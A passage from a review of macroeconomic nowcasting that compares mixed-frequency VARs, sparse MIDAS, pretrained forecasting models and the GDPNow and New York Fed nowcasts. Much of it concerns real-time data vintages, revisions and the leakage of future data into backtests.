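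Hecq and his co-authors compared three panels. The smallest had seven monthly series and the medium one 18. The largest had the same 18 but used weekly data for jobless claims, the money stock, the federal funds rate and share prices. They nowcast the ten quarters from early 2019 to mid-2021. Their results, converted to RMSEs, are relative to the small panel with one month of data:

| Panel | First month | First two months | All three months |
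|---|---|---|---|
| 7 monthly series | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 18 monthly series | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| 14 monthly and 4 weekly series | 1.06 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

The larger panels were more accurate with two months of data, but the small panel was more accurate with three. Ten quarters that include the pandemic are too few to establish which panel size is better, since one large miss in 2020 can reverse the ranking. The larger panels had higher correlations with GDP growth in the 1987–2018 data (0.77 and 0.79, against 0.74 for the small panel), so a better fit to past data did not predict which panel would be more accurate afterwards.

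A panel can also be too small. When Hopp kept only the five indicators that go back to 1947, every method became less accurate. But in the two later periods, his dynamic factor model did better with the first period's shorter list of indicators. A dozen or two well-chosen series seems a reasonable starting point for GDP, if they include some that are released early.

### Beyond the current quarter

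The gains shrink quickly when forecasts are made earlier. In Hauzenberger and colleagues' GDP results, the Gaussian process's error is 23 percent below the benchmark's at the end of the quarter, 7 percent below three months earlier, and 2 percent below five months earlier. The linear model's advantage drops from 36 percent to zero as soon as the target is the next quarter. The Gaussian process's advantage for the deflator is steadier, at 6 to 9 percent, but its deflator forecasts had not gained from data within the quarter.

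Unemployment is different because its level persists. If the rate has risen by half a point since the previous quarter, the random-walk forecast for the next quarter is also half a point higher. A jump in prices raises the price level but need not affect next quarter's inflation. If monthly inflation were independent from month to month, knowing two months of the current quarter would lower the RMSE for next quarter's inflation only from 1.45s to 1.41s. Actual inflation has a trend, so the gain should be somewhat larger, but it is unlikely to follow the pattern seen for unemployment.

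Hecq and colleagues report much larger gains in forecasting next-quarter GDP. Over 20 quarters ending in 2018, their method's RMSE relative to an AR benchmark was 0.64 with the small panel, 0.60 with the medium and 0.51 with the large. A VAR on quarterly averages had a relative RMSE of 0.86 with the small panel and 0.94 with the medium. This looks like strong evidence for both monthly data and large panels.

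But for each forecast, they picked the penalty that gave the smallest error for that same quarter's GDP growth, which no forecaster could have done in advance. The AR benchmark and the quarterly VAR had no such advantage. Least squares, which has no penalty to choose, scored 1.19 with the small mixed-frequency panel and 2.52 with the large one. The comparison shows that a mixed-frequency VAR needs shrinkage, but it is much weaker evidence of how far monthly data improve a forecast of the next quarter.

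### Calm quarters and recessions

Much of the measured gain for GDP comes from a few turbulent quarters. From 2016 to 2019, when growth stayed near its average, the ARMA benchmark was the most accurate of the twelve methods Hopp tested. Because GDP collapsed in the second quarter of 2020, the benchmark predicted another large fall in the third, but growth that quarter was the fastest on record. The nowcasts for 2019 that Hecq and his co-authors compared were almost identical and close to actual growth.

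When no month of the quarter was available, the autoregression was the most accurate method in McAlinn's longer test until the 2008 crisis. With two months of data, his synthesis was the most accurate over most of the 25 years. Data from within the quarter can therefore help in calm periods too, although the benefit is harder to detect because the benchmark's errors are already small.

Monthly data also helped to track the 2008–09 recession as it unfolded. Hauzenberger and colleagues found that their linear and Gaussian-process models gave almost the same predictions until the fourth quarter of 2008, when GDP fell most sharply. The linear model then predicted that GDP would keep falling at that pace in early 2009, which was too fast. The Gaussian process responded less to the monthly data, and its prediction was almost exactly right. In the second quarter of 2020 this weaker response was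 a drawback, because the Gaussian process's nowcast barely changed as the April figures came in.

For unemployment, the proportional gain is the same in recessions as at other times. Every entry in the random-walk table is a multiple of s, so two months of data reduce the error by the same percentage whether monthly shocks are small or large. But if s rises from 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points in a downturn, the absolute reduction in the RMSE grows from 0.11 to 0.33 points.

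## Tests on archived data vintages

Nearly all the results so far come from revised data. A forecaster in 2008 had earlier versions of those figures, some quite different from today's. Real-time tests use the earlier versions, which makes the tests better evidence but also easier to get wrong.

### Building a vintage panel

ALFRED, the St. Louis Fed's archive, stores every published value of a series with the date on which it became public. To reconstruct the data for a past day, a researcher takes the latest value for each month or quarter that was public on that day. Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, give the first quarter of 2022 as an example:

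| Vintage | Latest release | GDP growth in the first quarter of 2022, annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2022 | None | No figure yet |
| 30 April 2022 | Advance estimate, 28 April | −1.4% |
| 31 May 2022 | Second estimate, 26 May | −1.5% |
| 30 June 2022 | Third estimate, 29 June | −1.6% |

A nowcast of the second quarter dated 31 May has to use −1.5 percent for the first quarter, the figure available on that date. Every other series also has to be used as it stood on the forecast date, so each date needs its own dataset. The researcher also has to re-estimate the model on each dataset, because coefficients estimated later would reflect data that were not yet available.

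The St. Louis Fed's archived FRED-MD files, which start in 1999, save researchers much of this work for the monthly indicators. The FRED-QD archive starts only in 2018, so it leaves just 34 quarters to nowcast through the third quarter of 2026, several of them during the pandemic. Researchers therefore get past versions of GDP from other sources. Beyhum and Striaukas use ALFRED, while Sikand and Zhang (2026), in *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data*, use the Philadelphia Fed's Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists. The Philadelphia Fed's quarterly vintages generally contain the advance estimate for the previous quarter, and its monthly vintages track the advance, second and third estimates.

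The file names are easy to misread. A researcher who treats the August 2019 FRED-MD file as available on 1 August, rather than at the end of the month, gives the model almost a month of extra data. It is also a mistake to date a nowcast 31 August and use August's payrolls, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not publish until September.

The list of series changes too. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, count 112 series in the first FRED-MD file and 126 in the December 2024 file. They add each series to their test when it first appears in the files, so their averages cover a changing set. Beyhum and Striaukas keep only the series that appear in every file they use and drop the financial ones, which leaves 76. Their panel is constant, but choosing it requires knowing in advance which series would stay in the files. Neither choice is likely to change the results much,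 but two tests described as using FRED-MD can have very different panels.

Some hindsight is hard to avoid even with archived data. Carriero and colleagues point out that they use McCracken and Ng's transformation codes, which are based on the full revised sample. A forecaster in 1999 might have chosen other codes, and the choice can matter a lot for prices.

### How much the figures change

Agyekum and Obese counted the revisions to six series since 2000. The table shows five of the series. The sixth, an interest-rate spread, is never revised.

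| Series | Average number of revisions per observation | Share of observations ever revised |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 1.9 | 58% |
| CPI | 5.0 | 97% |
| Real GDP | 10.3 | 99% |
| PCE price index | 10.7 | 99.7% |
| Payroll employment | 12.9 | 99.7% |

The unemployment rate changes little between vintages because the Bureau of Labor Statistics mostly revises only its seasonal adjustment. The CPI changes more often, but its revisions are very small, with a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points of annual inflation. For payroll growth over a year, the standard deviation is 0.40 percentage points, which is more than 600,000 jobs at today's level of employment.

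The paper's figures for GDP and PCE prices are much larger. The standard deviation of revisions is 4.5 points for annual GDP growth and 3.2 points for annual PCE inflation. The largest GDP revision is 15.1 points, which Agyekum and Obese link to a 2023 update of the national accounts. But Carriero and colleagues cite an average revision of just over one point for quarterly growth at an annual rate. The paper's figure for annual growth is about four times as large, even though growth over a year averages four such quarters and its revisions should normally be smaller.

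A change of price base would produce numbers like these. The Bureau of Economic Analysis has moved the base year for real GDP five times since 2000, most recently in September 2023, from 2012 to 2017. Its first figure for the third quarter of 2022 was about $20.0 trillion in 2012 dollars, and its first figure for the third quarter of 2023 was about $22.5 trillion in 2017 dollars. Dividing the second by the first gives growth of more than 12 percent, although the economy grew by only about 3 percent. Comparing that 12 percent with today's figure gives an apparent revision of about −9 percentage points.

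The pattern in the table fits this explanation well:

- A later base year raises the level of real GDP and lowers the level of a price index. First-release growth across the change is then too high for GDP and too low for PCE prices, so the apparent revisions should be negative for GDP and positive for PCE prices. The reported averages are −1.8 and +1.4 points.
- Each change distorts four quarters of annual growth, so five changes distort about 20 of the 105 quarters. If the error is −10 points each time, the average revision is −1.9 points and the standard deviation 3.9, close to the reported −1.8 and 4.5.
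- The CPI and payrolls had no change of base in these years, and their revisions look normal.

Agyekum and Obese say they use annual growth rates to avoid breaks from changes of base, but this works only if both levels in each growth rate come from the same vintage. The revision sizes they report for GDP and PCE are therefore almost certainly wrong, and the error may also affect their forecasting results. The revision counts in the table are less sensitive, although every change of base adds one revision to each earlier GDP and PCE figure.

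A GDP revision of about one percentage point at an annual rate is more plausible, though still large compared with the errors of a good nowcast. By contrast, the first release removes most of the uncertainty about unemployment and CPI inflation.

### News and noise

Revisions can arise in two ways, and the difference affects how a forecaster should use new data. Let p be the first release and x the final figure, both as deviations from their averages.

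If revisions remove **noise**, the first release is the final figure plus a measurement error:

p = x + n

The first release p is the final figure x plus an error n that is unrelated to x. First releases therefore vary more than final figures, and an unusually high first release will probably be revised down. If x has a variance of 4 and n a variance of 1, the best estimate of x is 0.8p, with x and p measured from their averages. When a first release is 2 points above average, the final figure is therefore expected to be only 1.6 points above average.

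If revisions add **news**, the first release is already the best estimate that the agency could have made:

x = p + v

The revision v reflects later information and is unrelated to p, so final figures vary more than first releases, and nobody can predict the direction of the revision from the first release. Real revisions can contain both news to the statistical agency, such as a late tax return, and noise, such as an error in a small early sample.

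#### Estimating on first releases

Any single vintage mixes heavily revised figures with new ones. On 31 May 2022, April's payroll figure was a first release, March's had been revised once, and those from 2010 had been revised many times. A regression on that vintage mostly measures how GDP moves with heavily revised indicators, but the forecaster then applies the coefficients to figures that the agencies have barely revised.

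Koenig, Dolmas and Piger (2003), in *The Use and Abuse of Real-Time Data in Economic Forecasting*, argue against this common practice. They recommend estimating the equation on the figures that were available at each past date, so that the estimation data resemble the data used to make the forecast.

Suppose GDP growth rises by 0.5 points for each point of x, and the indicator has the noise described above. A regression on revised data gives a coefficient of 0.5. The best coefficient on a first release is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, which a regression on first releases estimates directly. For a first release 2 points above average, the two coefficients add 1.0 and 0.8 points to the nowcast. Using 0.4 instead of 0.5 reduces the error variance due to the noise by a fifth. If revisions are pure news, both regressions give 0.5 on average, so using first releases does little harm.

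When an equation uses several indicators, estimating it on first releases also shifts weight towards the less noisy ones. Koenig and his co-authors tested the idea on an equation that predicts GDP growth from monthly production, employment and retail sales. Estimating it on first releases produced clearly more accurate forecasts than estimating it conventionally.

Estimating on first releases limits the sample because it requires an archived vintage for every quarter. FRED-MD's archive provides about 109 quarters, while a single current file goes back to 1959. Most real-time tests therefore still use one vintage per forecast. For example, Schorfheide and Song estimate their mixed-frequency VAR on the latest vintage available at each date and do not use the pattern of past revisions.

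### Choosing the "actual" value

A real-time test also needs a figure to score the forecasts against, and the choice of figure can change which forecast ranks higher. For the third quarter of 2026, a forecast of 3.5 percent growth is closer to the advance estimate than one of 4.2 percent, but the 4.2 percent forecast is closer to the second estimate.

Researchers compare their forecasts with different vintages of the data. Beyhum and Striaukas use the advance estimate, because their model is meant to predict it. Carriero and colleagues use the vintage from about six months after the target month, which avoids the noisiest early figures without bringing in many years of later revisions. Schorfheide and Song use the January 2012 vintage for all their forecasts. They acknowledge that the first release may better reflect what a forecaster cares about, but consider the latest figure closer to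 the truth.

The choice of which release to score forecasts against can change the relative RMSE even if it doesn't change the ranking. If a model has an RMSE of 1.0 against the advance estimate and its benchmark has 2.0, the ratio is 0.50. If a later figure differs from the advance estimate by an unpredictable revision with a standard deviation of 1, the RMSEs against that figure are 1.41 and 2.24. The ratio is then 0.63, so the model's advantage looks smaller even though its forecasts are the same.

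In *A Flexible Mixed-Frequency Vector Autoregression with a Steady-State Prior* (2019), the mixed-frequency models improved GDP forecasts more when tested against the second published vintage than when tested against the paper's main choice of outcome. Relative RMSEs from studies that use different outcomes are therefore not directly comparable.

### The mixed-frequency VAR

Schorfheide and Song tested monthly data by making real-time forecasts at the end of each month from July 1997 to January 2010, leaving out four months with incomplete vintages. They compared a mixed-frequency VAR, which has three quarterly and eight monthly variables, with a VAR that uses the same eleven variables but averages the monthly ones to quarters. The difference in accuracy therefore measures the value of monthly data rather than of extra indicators.

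At the end of the first month of a quarter, neither model has production, price or employment data for that quarter. The mixed-frequency VAR still had a 15 percent lower RMSE for current-quarter GDP growth than the other model. It can use how the data changed from month to month in the previous quarter, and it has one month of interest rates and share prices for the current quarter. The table shows the RMSE reductions later in the quarter. The last column gives the reduction expected for unemployment if it follows a random walk.

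| Months of data for the current quarter | GDP growth | Inflation | Unemployment | Unemployment, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 15% | Between 40% and 80% | 40% | 47% |
| Two | 27% | 70% | 65% | 77% |

The gains for unemployment are close to those from the random-walk calculation but somewhat smaller, perhaps because the quarterly VAR includes ten other variables, while the calculation uses only past unemployment. For inflation and unemployment, most of the gain comes from already knowing part of the quarterly average, so data revisions can do little to reduce it.

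The GDP result is more informative, because data revisions could have made the monthly indicators much less useful. The first month of data left the mixed-frequency VAR's gain at 15 percent, and the second raised it to 27 percent. In forecasts for the next quarter, the number of months available from the current quarter no longer clearly mattered. Three quarters after the current one, the model's advantage for GDP had disappeared.

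In 28 of the end-of-month vintages, consumer spending for the last month of the previous quarter was not due until a few days later. Without that figure, the quarterly VAR would have lost the whole quarter, while the mixed-frequency VAR would have lost only one month. Schorfheide and Song gave both models the figure early. Otherwise, part of the mixed-frequency VAR's measured gain would have come from the timing of data releases.

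The test includes the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 but ends in early 2010. *A Flexible Mixed-Frequency Vector Autoregression with a Steady-State Prior* also finds mixed-frequency models useful for monthly unemployment. For monthly inflation, they were about as accurate as an ordinary monthly VAR, so adding quarterly variables did little to improve the forecasts.

### Sparse MIDAS and the advance estimate

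Beyhum and Striaukas tested their MIDAS regression, which combines factors with the sparse-group LASSO of Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas, against versions that used only the factors or only the LASSO. The target was the advance estimate of GDP growth. The estimation sample initially ran from 1984 to 2007 and grew with each new quarter.

The table shows RMSEs relative to an AR(4) for the 48 quarters from 2008 to 2019.

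| Method | Two months before end of quarter | One month before | End of quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Sparse-group LASSO | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Both | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

The AR(4) had an RMSE of 1.9 percentage points at an annual rate, compared with 1.4 for the sparse-group LASSO at the end of the quarter. The factors alone were clearly less accurate at all three dates, and adding them to the sparse regression made almost no difference. This is evidence that selecting indicators helps, which the tests on revised data did not settle. But the sparse regression also used the weekly financial data, while the factors came only from the monthly series, so the comparison does not show that only a few indicators matter. Striaukas helped to develop both sparse methods, so an independent test would be valuable.

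Adding the ten quarters to mid-2022 greatly changes the relative RMSEs at the end of the quarter, to 0.58 for the factors, 0.56 for the sparse-group LASSO and 0.25 for the combination. But the AR(4)'s RMSE rises to 9.6 points, which means that about 97 percent of its squared error comes from those ten quarters. The full-sample figures therefore mainly measure performance during the pandemic and rest on very few independent observations.

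In normal times, forecasters can replace the factors with a ready-made index of real activity without losing accuracy. Beyhum and Striaukas tried the Chicago Fed's National Activity Index and the Aruoba–Diebold–Scotti index, a weekly measure of business conditions. For 2008–2019, the relative RMSEs at the end of the quarter were 0.73 and 0.74, slightly better than the 0.76 with their own factors. A financial conditions index did much worse, at 0.92.

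The dates in the table may be about a month too early. Beyhum and Striaukas describe the end-of-quarter equation as using all three months of the quarter, but the FRED-MD file with the last of those months comes out at about the same time as the advance estimate. If the test used three full months, the last column shows a nowcast made about a month after the quarter ended, and the other columns would also shift by about a month.

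The real-time results look similar to those on revised data. The sparse-group LASSO gained 27 percent, as did Schorfheide and Song's VAR with two months of data. In Hauzenberger and colleagues' test on revised data, the corresponding gains at the end of the quarter were 23 and 36 percent. The match is partly luck, because the benchmarks, periods and error measures differ. But a gain of roughly 25 percent by the end of the quarter does not seem to depend on revised data.

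### The same models on both kinds of data

To measure the effect of revisions directly, a researcher has to run the same models on real-time and revised data. Agyekum and Obese did this for CPI inflation over the past year, forecasting it 3, 6 and 12 months ahead from 2007 onwards. Their nine predictors include CPI and PCE inflation, unemployment, and the growth of payrolls and GDP. They scored both sets of forecasts against the latest CPI figures. The table gives RMSEs in percentage points:

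| Model | 3 months, real-time | 3 months, revised | 12 months, real-time | 12 months, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| Phillips curve | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Linear regression, nine predictors | 0.97 | 0.90 | 2.17 | 1.78 |
| Elastic net | 0.91 | 0.85 | 2.00 | 1.77 |
| Random forest | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.91 | 1.80 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1.30 | 1.45 |

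The elastic net is a linear regression that combines the LASSO and ridge penalties. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

Agyekum and Obese conclude that using real-time rather than revised data makes little difference to accuracy. That is clearly true of the random walk and the Phillips curve, which use only CPI inflation and unemployment, but the difference is substantial for the two linear models with all nine predictors. A year ahead, the linear regression beats the random walk by 17 percent on revised data but is slightly worse than it in real time.

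Only one difference between real-time and revised data is statistically significant, and the authors attribute it to a numerical error. But the year-ahead forecasts overlap, and the inflation surge of 2021–22 dominates the errors, so the test could easily miss a real difference. Gradient boosting's advantage over the Phillips curve is also less certain than it appears in the table. Of twelve real-time comparisons between machine learning and the Phillips curve, only one was significant at the 10 percent level, about what chance alone would produce.

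#### A different ranking of predictors

Agyekum and Obese calculated SHAP values, which split each of the random forest's forecasts into contributions from the predictors. The table shows the average size of each predictor's contribution to the three-month forecast, in percentage points.

| Predictor | Real-time data | Revised data |
|---|---|---|
| CPI inflation, latest month | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| PCE inflation | 0.04 | 0.78 |
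| Payroll growth | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| GDP growth | 0.06 | 0.12 |

PCE inflation is the most important of the nine predictors on revised data but almost irrelevant in real time. The random forest's RMSE hardly changes, because CPI and PCE inflation normally move together and either can replace the other. Agyekum and Obese attribute the switch to large revisions to PCE prices, which make early figures unreliable, so the model relies on the CPI instead.

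But those large revisions probably come from mixing price bases. If the real-time predictors contain the same error, PCE inflation would appear to drop by several points for a year after each change of base. A random forest would correctly give such a series little weight, while a linear regression would become less accurate. The accuracy table shows the same pattern. Until someone settles whether the predictors contain this error by recalculating annual growth within each vintage, the paper is weak evidence that real-time PCE data are useless for forecasting inflation.

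A ranking of predictors from revised data may still not describe what would have helped a forecaster at the time, because two models can be equally accurate while relying on different series. This also applies to the rankings in the earlier tests of inflation forecasts.

Other evidence suggests that the effect of revisions depends on the variable being forecast. *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions* (2020) compares a small VAR's forecasts from real-time and revised data, apparently for the euro area. During the 2008–09 recession, the real-time forecasts of unemployment were consistently lower than the forecasts from revised data, and the latter followed actual unemployment more closely. Carriero and colleagues also cite a study of bond returns in which macroeconomic data lost much of their predictive power once the researchers switched to real-time figures.

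### Pretrained forecasting models

Archived vintages alone cannot keep future information out of tests of time-series foundation models, a newer kind of model. Companies and universities train these neural networks on huge collections of data so that users can forecast a new series without estimating anything. Google's TimesFM, for example, was trained on about 100 billion observations. Carriero and colleagues distinguish two ways in which future information can leak into a test of such a model.

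The first is temporal contamination. Suppose a researcher gives a model released in 2025 the unemployment data available in September 2008 and asks for a forecast of 2009. If the training data included U.S. unemployment up to 2024, the model may partly reproduce the actual path. Restricting the test inputs to data available in September 2008 doesn't prevent this, because the later figures have already shaped the model's parameters.

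The second is revision bias. Even if the training data end in 2007, a file downloaded years later contains revisions that nobody had in 2007. The model is then fitted to revised figures, but a forecaster at the time would have had to apply it to first releases.

Outsiders can rarely check what a model's training data contained. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark with 100 forecasting tasks, relies on developers to report any overlap between its tasks and their models' training data. Developers reported overlap on 28 percent of the tasks for Moirai-2.0, 10 percent for TimesFM-2.5 and zero for Amazon's Chronos-2. On the affected tasks, the benchmark replaces the model's score with that of an older model that had no overlap.

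Shchur and colleagues do not count the same dataset at another frequency as overlap, so a developer could train a model on quarterly averages of the unemployment rate and report no overlap with a test on the monthly rate. Their rule also doesn't cover data revisions.

Training on artificial data avoids the first kind of leak. TabPFN, for example, was trained on artificial tables, so it could not have memorised the unemployment rate, but Goulet Coulombe still tested it on revised data.

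#### How MACROCAST prevents leaks

Carriero and colleagues designed MACROCAST to rule out both leaks. It has about one million parameters, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2. They trained it in two stages.

In the first stage, the model learned from about ten million artificial series. Some had trends and seasonal cycles, and others had sudden breaks, spikes or a tendency to return to an average. This stage used no actual economic data and took a little more than a day on one graphics processor.

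The second stage adapts the model to the U.S. economy and starts afresh for every FRED-MD vintage:

1. Take the file as it stood in that month and estimate a dynamic factor model, several Bayesian VARs and a separate autoregression for each series.
2. Use these models to simulate artificial histories of the economy, each 400 months long. Create further histories by joining together random blocks of the actual file, between two and eight years long.
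3. Train the model on samples from the resulting 2,100 histories, with a little random noise added to imitate measurement error and revisions.
4. Forecast from the same vintage, then discard the adapted version and start again from the first-stage model for the next month.

The simulations are necessary because a single vintage has too few months to train a neural network. They reproduce features of the data such as common movements and persistence, but only as they appeared at the time. Training in step 3 takes about nine minutes, and a complete update takes less than 45 minutes. Repeating the update for about 300 vintages is feasible, but with a model a hundred times larger it would require a very large amount of computation.

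The tests still involve a small amount of hindsight. The list of excluded series, like the transformation codes, comes from later data, as Carriero and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers in 2026 also chose the kinds of artificial series knowing that economies have sudden breaks and crises.

#### Results on 123 monthly series

The test covers 123 FRED-MD series from August 1999 to December 2024, leaving out forecasts for January to June 2020. The models forecast each series as transformed by its code, so for unemployment they forecast the change in a particular month, not the level. The table shows RMSEs relative to an autoregression with one lag. "Current month" is the month in the file's name, for which the file has no data yet.

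| Target | Model | Current month | 1 month ahead | 3 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All series (median) | MACROCAST | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| All series (median) | Chronos-2 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| All series (median) | Bayesian VAR | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| All series (median) | Factor model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Unemployment | MACROCAST | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
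| Unemployment | Chronos-2 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Unemployment | Bayesian VAR | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| Unemployment | Factor model | 1.01 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Payroll employment | MACROCAST | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Payroll employment | Chronos-2 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Payroll employment | Bayesian VAR | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| Payroll employment | Factor model | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.02 |

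MACROCAST's gains over the benchmark were tiny for the typical series, but it rarely did much worse. One month ahead, it was more accurate for 86 percent of the series, and only about 1 percent had a relative RMSE above 1.10. The gains were much larger for payroll employment, at 25 percent one month ahead and 10 percent a year ahead.

For unemployment, the older Bayesian VAR was clearly better than MACROCAST in the first two months. It uses only the data vintage available at each date, so leaked data cannot explain its advantage. For the typical price series, MACROCAST improved on the benchmark by about 4 percent one month ahead and hardly at all after that. Most price series have transformation code 6, so this small gain is for changes in inflation, where an autoregression is a weak benchmark.

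MACROCAST's gains for employment and unemployment were largest around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. In calm years the autoregression was hard to beat, and from 2022 to 2024 it forecast unemployment more accurately than MACROCAST did.

The comparison with Chronos-2 gives only indirect evidence about leaks. Chronos-2, whose training data outsiders cannot fully check, was about as accurate overall as a model that cannot have been trained on future data. Leaked data may therefore explain little of Chronos-2's average accuracy. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Chronos-2's much larger gains for housing, up to 24 percent at the one-year horizon, could reflect either leaked data or better forecasting.

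MACROCAST forecasts monthly series, so it provides no evidence on GDP. A forecaster could average its monthly unemployment forecasts over a quarter, but would need a bridge equation or another mixed-frequency model to turn its production and employment forecasts into a forecast of GDP growth. Carriero and colleagues call mixed-frequency data a natural extension.

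## The record of nowcasts published before the official figures

A central bank's record of nowcasts published before the official figures is stronger evidence than a backtest, even one with perfect archived vintages. A researcher running a backtest knows how the past turned out and can use that knowledge to choose the indicators and the test period.

The record of published nowcasts grows by only four quarters a year. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, an RMSE from 56 quarters has a standard error of about 9 percent, so a small difference between two systems is weak evidence that one is better. Banks also change their models, so an average error over many years mixes several versions. Because each nowcast combines many series, its errors don't show how much any one series helped.

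The systems in this section use their own inputs, some of which are also in FRED-MD, including production, payrolls, retail sales and housing starts. GDPNow, the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, also uses the purchasing managers' surveys that FRED-MD lost in 2016, and data on foreign trade and construction spending that FRED-MD does not have. GDPNow's record is therefore only a rough guide to how well a model built on FRED-MD would do.

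### GDPNow

The Atlanta Fed starts its GDPNow nowcasts about 90 days before each advance estimate and updates them six or seven times a month. According to the bank's *GDPNow* page, nobody adjusts the results by judgement, and the code changes only between quarters. All the nowcasts for a quarter therefore come from the same version of the code.

The model imitates how the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) builds up GDP, forecasting 13 components separately and adding them up. For most components it combines two forecasts. One comes from bridge equations on the monthly data that the BEA uses, with a factor model helping to fill in the missing months. The other comes from a Bayesian VAR that uses only past quarterly figures.

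Patrick Higgins (2025), in *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times*, works through an example. He created GDPNow, and the example is its forecast of business investment in structures for the third quarter of 2025, as of early October:

1. Construction spending was available for July only. The model forecast August and September, which gave a fall of 6.8 percent for the quarter at an annual rate.
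2. The bridge equation, y = 0.95 + 0.97x, turned this into a forecast of −5.6 percent for structures other than mines and wells.
3. Adding mines and wells, which make up 9 percent of the total, lowered the forecast to −6.3 percent.
4. The VAR forecast was −1.7 percent. With weights of 0.875 on the monthly data and 0.125 on the VAR, the result was −5.8 percent.

At the end of July, before any monthly data for the quarter had come out, the weight on the bridge equations was only 0.21. The equation in step 2 is close to y = x because construction spending is nearly the same as the official component, and their growth rates have had a correlation of 0.97 since 1985. The link is much weaker for software and other intellectual property, where the model has to use payrolls in related industries.

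#### The size of the errors

The Atlanta Fed reports that the final nowcasts for the 56 quarters from mid-2011 to mid-2025 missed the advance estimate by an average of 0.77 percentage points, with an RMSE of 1.17. An older version of its page listed an average miss of 0.82 and an RMSE of 1.22 for the period through the third quarter of 2022. The two sets of figures imply an average miss of roughly 0.6 points in the 11 quarters added since.

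Normally distributed errors with an average size of 0.77 would have an RMSE of about 0.97. The actual RMSE is higher because of a few very large misses, and is almost the same as the 1.15 from the bank's backtest on revised data for 2000–2013. The two periods differ, so this is only weak evidence that the backtest was realistic, but the model's errors clearly did not become much larger once the bank began publishing its nowcasts.

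Nowcasts become more accurate as data come in. In *Some Background on GDPNow* (Higgins, 2019), the average error for 2011–2019 falls from about 1.1 points 90 days before the advance estimate to about 0.5 points just before it. Individual quarters don't always follow this pattern. The nowcasts for the first quarter of 2017 converged on the advance estimate, but those for the second quarter of 2019 did not.

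Errors in the components also tend to offset each other. The average errors in six contributions to growth ranged from 0.08 points for residential investment to 0.43 for net exports. If these errors were unrelated, they would produce an average GDP error of about 0.77 points, but the actual average was 0.58. One likely reason is that unexpected imports often end up in inventories, so a forecaster who misses both makes two errors with opposite signs.

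Anyone who downloads the record from FRED should check the latest quarters. The St. Louis Fed's *Table Data* page for GDPNow, last updated in June 2026, lists 4.2 percent for the fourth quarter of 2025, but the final nowcast was 3.0 percent.

#### Gold and medicines in early 2025

Imports are subtracted in calculating GDP because spending and inventories include imported goods, which the country did not produce. In early 2025, businesses rushed to bring in goods ahead of possible tariffs, and gold imports also surged. The national accounts leave out gold that investors hold, so the gold imports should not have lowered GDP. But GDPNow's trade equations used the ordinary import figures, which included this gold, and no matching rise in spending or inventories offset it.

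GDPNow's final nowcast for first-quarter growth in 2025 was −2.7 percent. By September 2025, the BEA estimated that growth had been −0.6 percent. According to Higgins, GDPNow's error against the advance estimate was its largest since 2020. While still publishing nowcasts for the quarter, the Atlanta Fed introduced a second version of the model that adjusted for gold. That version's error was smaller but still notable.

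Imports of medicines caused a different problem. They jumped in March 2025, while the Census Bureau's figures for wholesale inventories hardly rose. The BEA decided that the goods must be in storage and used its judgement to raise its inventory estimate. GDPNow normally uses revisions to the Census figures to predict revisions to the BEA's, a method that had worked well for years. But it predicted first-quarter inventory investment of $97 billion, and the BEA published $160 billion. The higher first-quarter figure meant that inventory investment had further to fall in the second quarter, which lowered the nowcast for second-quarter growth by about 1.1 percentage points.

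In both cases, a relation that had held for years broke down for a reason an analyst could look up. Judgement can help in such quarters, but it would also make the record harder to interpret, because nobody could separate the model's accuracy from the analyst's.

Trade data again caused problems for the nowcast in the fourth quarter of 2025. On 8 January, the Atlanta Fed (2026) raised its nowcast for that quarter from 2.9 to 5.4 percent, mostly because the contribution of net exports rose from −0.3 to 2.0 percentage points. By February the nowcast had fallen back to 3.0 percent. The Bureau of Economic Analysis then published an advance estimate of 1.4 percent, which it later cut to 0.7 percent.

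Economists did not do much better. The average forecast in a Reuters survey was 3.0 percent, according to investingLive's *Atlanta Fed GDP now growth estimate for the 1st quarter 3.1%* (2026). Economists in a Wall Street Journal survey expected 2.5 percent, according to FloorDaily's *GDP Grew at 1.4% Rate in Q4 2025* (2026).

### The New York Fed Staff Nowcast

The New York Fed's weekly nowcast comes from a dynamic factor model of a few dozen public indicators. Unlike GDPNow, it does not build GDP up from its components, so the same data can move the two nowcasts in opposite directions. When a trade report in early September 2025 showed a surge in imports, the New York nowcast rose slightly, because imports usually grow when the economy does. In GDPNow, the estimated contribution of net exports fell from about 0.7 percentage points to 0.3, but stronger consumption and equipment investment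 kept the total unchanged.

The most careful study of its accuracy is Siliverstovs (2021), *New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality*. He compared the nowcasts for 2002 to mid-2020 with a forecast that repeats the average growth rate since 1970. The table shows his results for 2002–2019, measured against the advance estimate and converted to RMSEs relative to that historical-mean forecast.

| Weeks before advance estimate | Expansions (65 quarters) | Recession of 2007–09 (7 quarters) | All 72 quarters |
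|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.34 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
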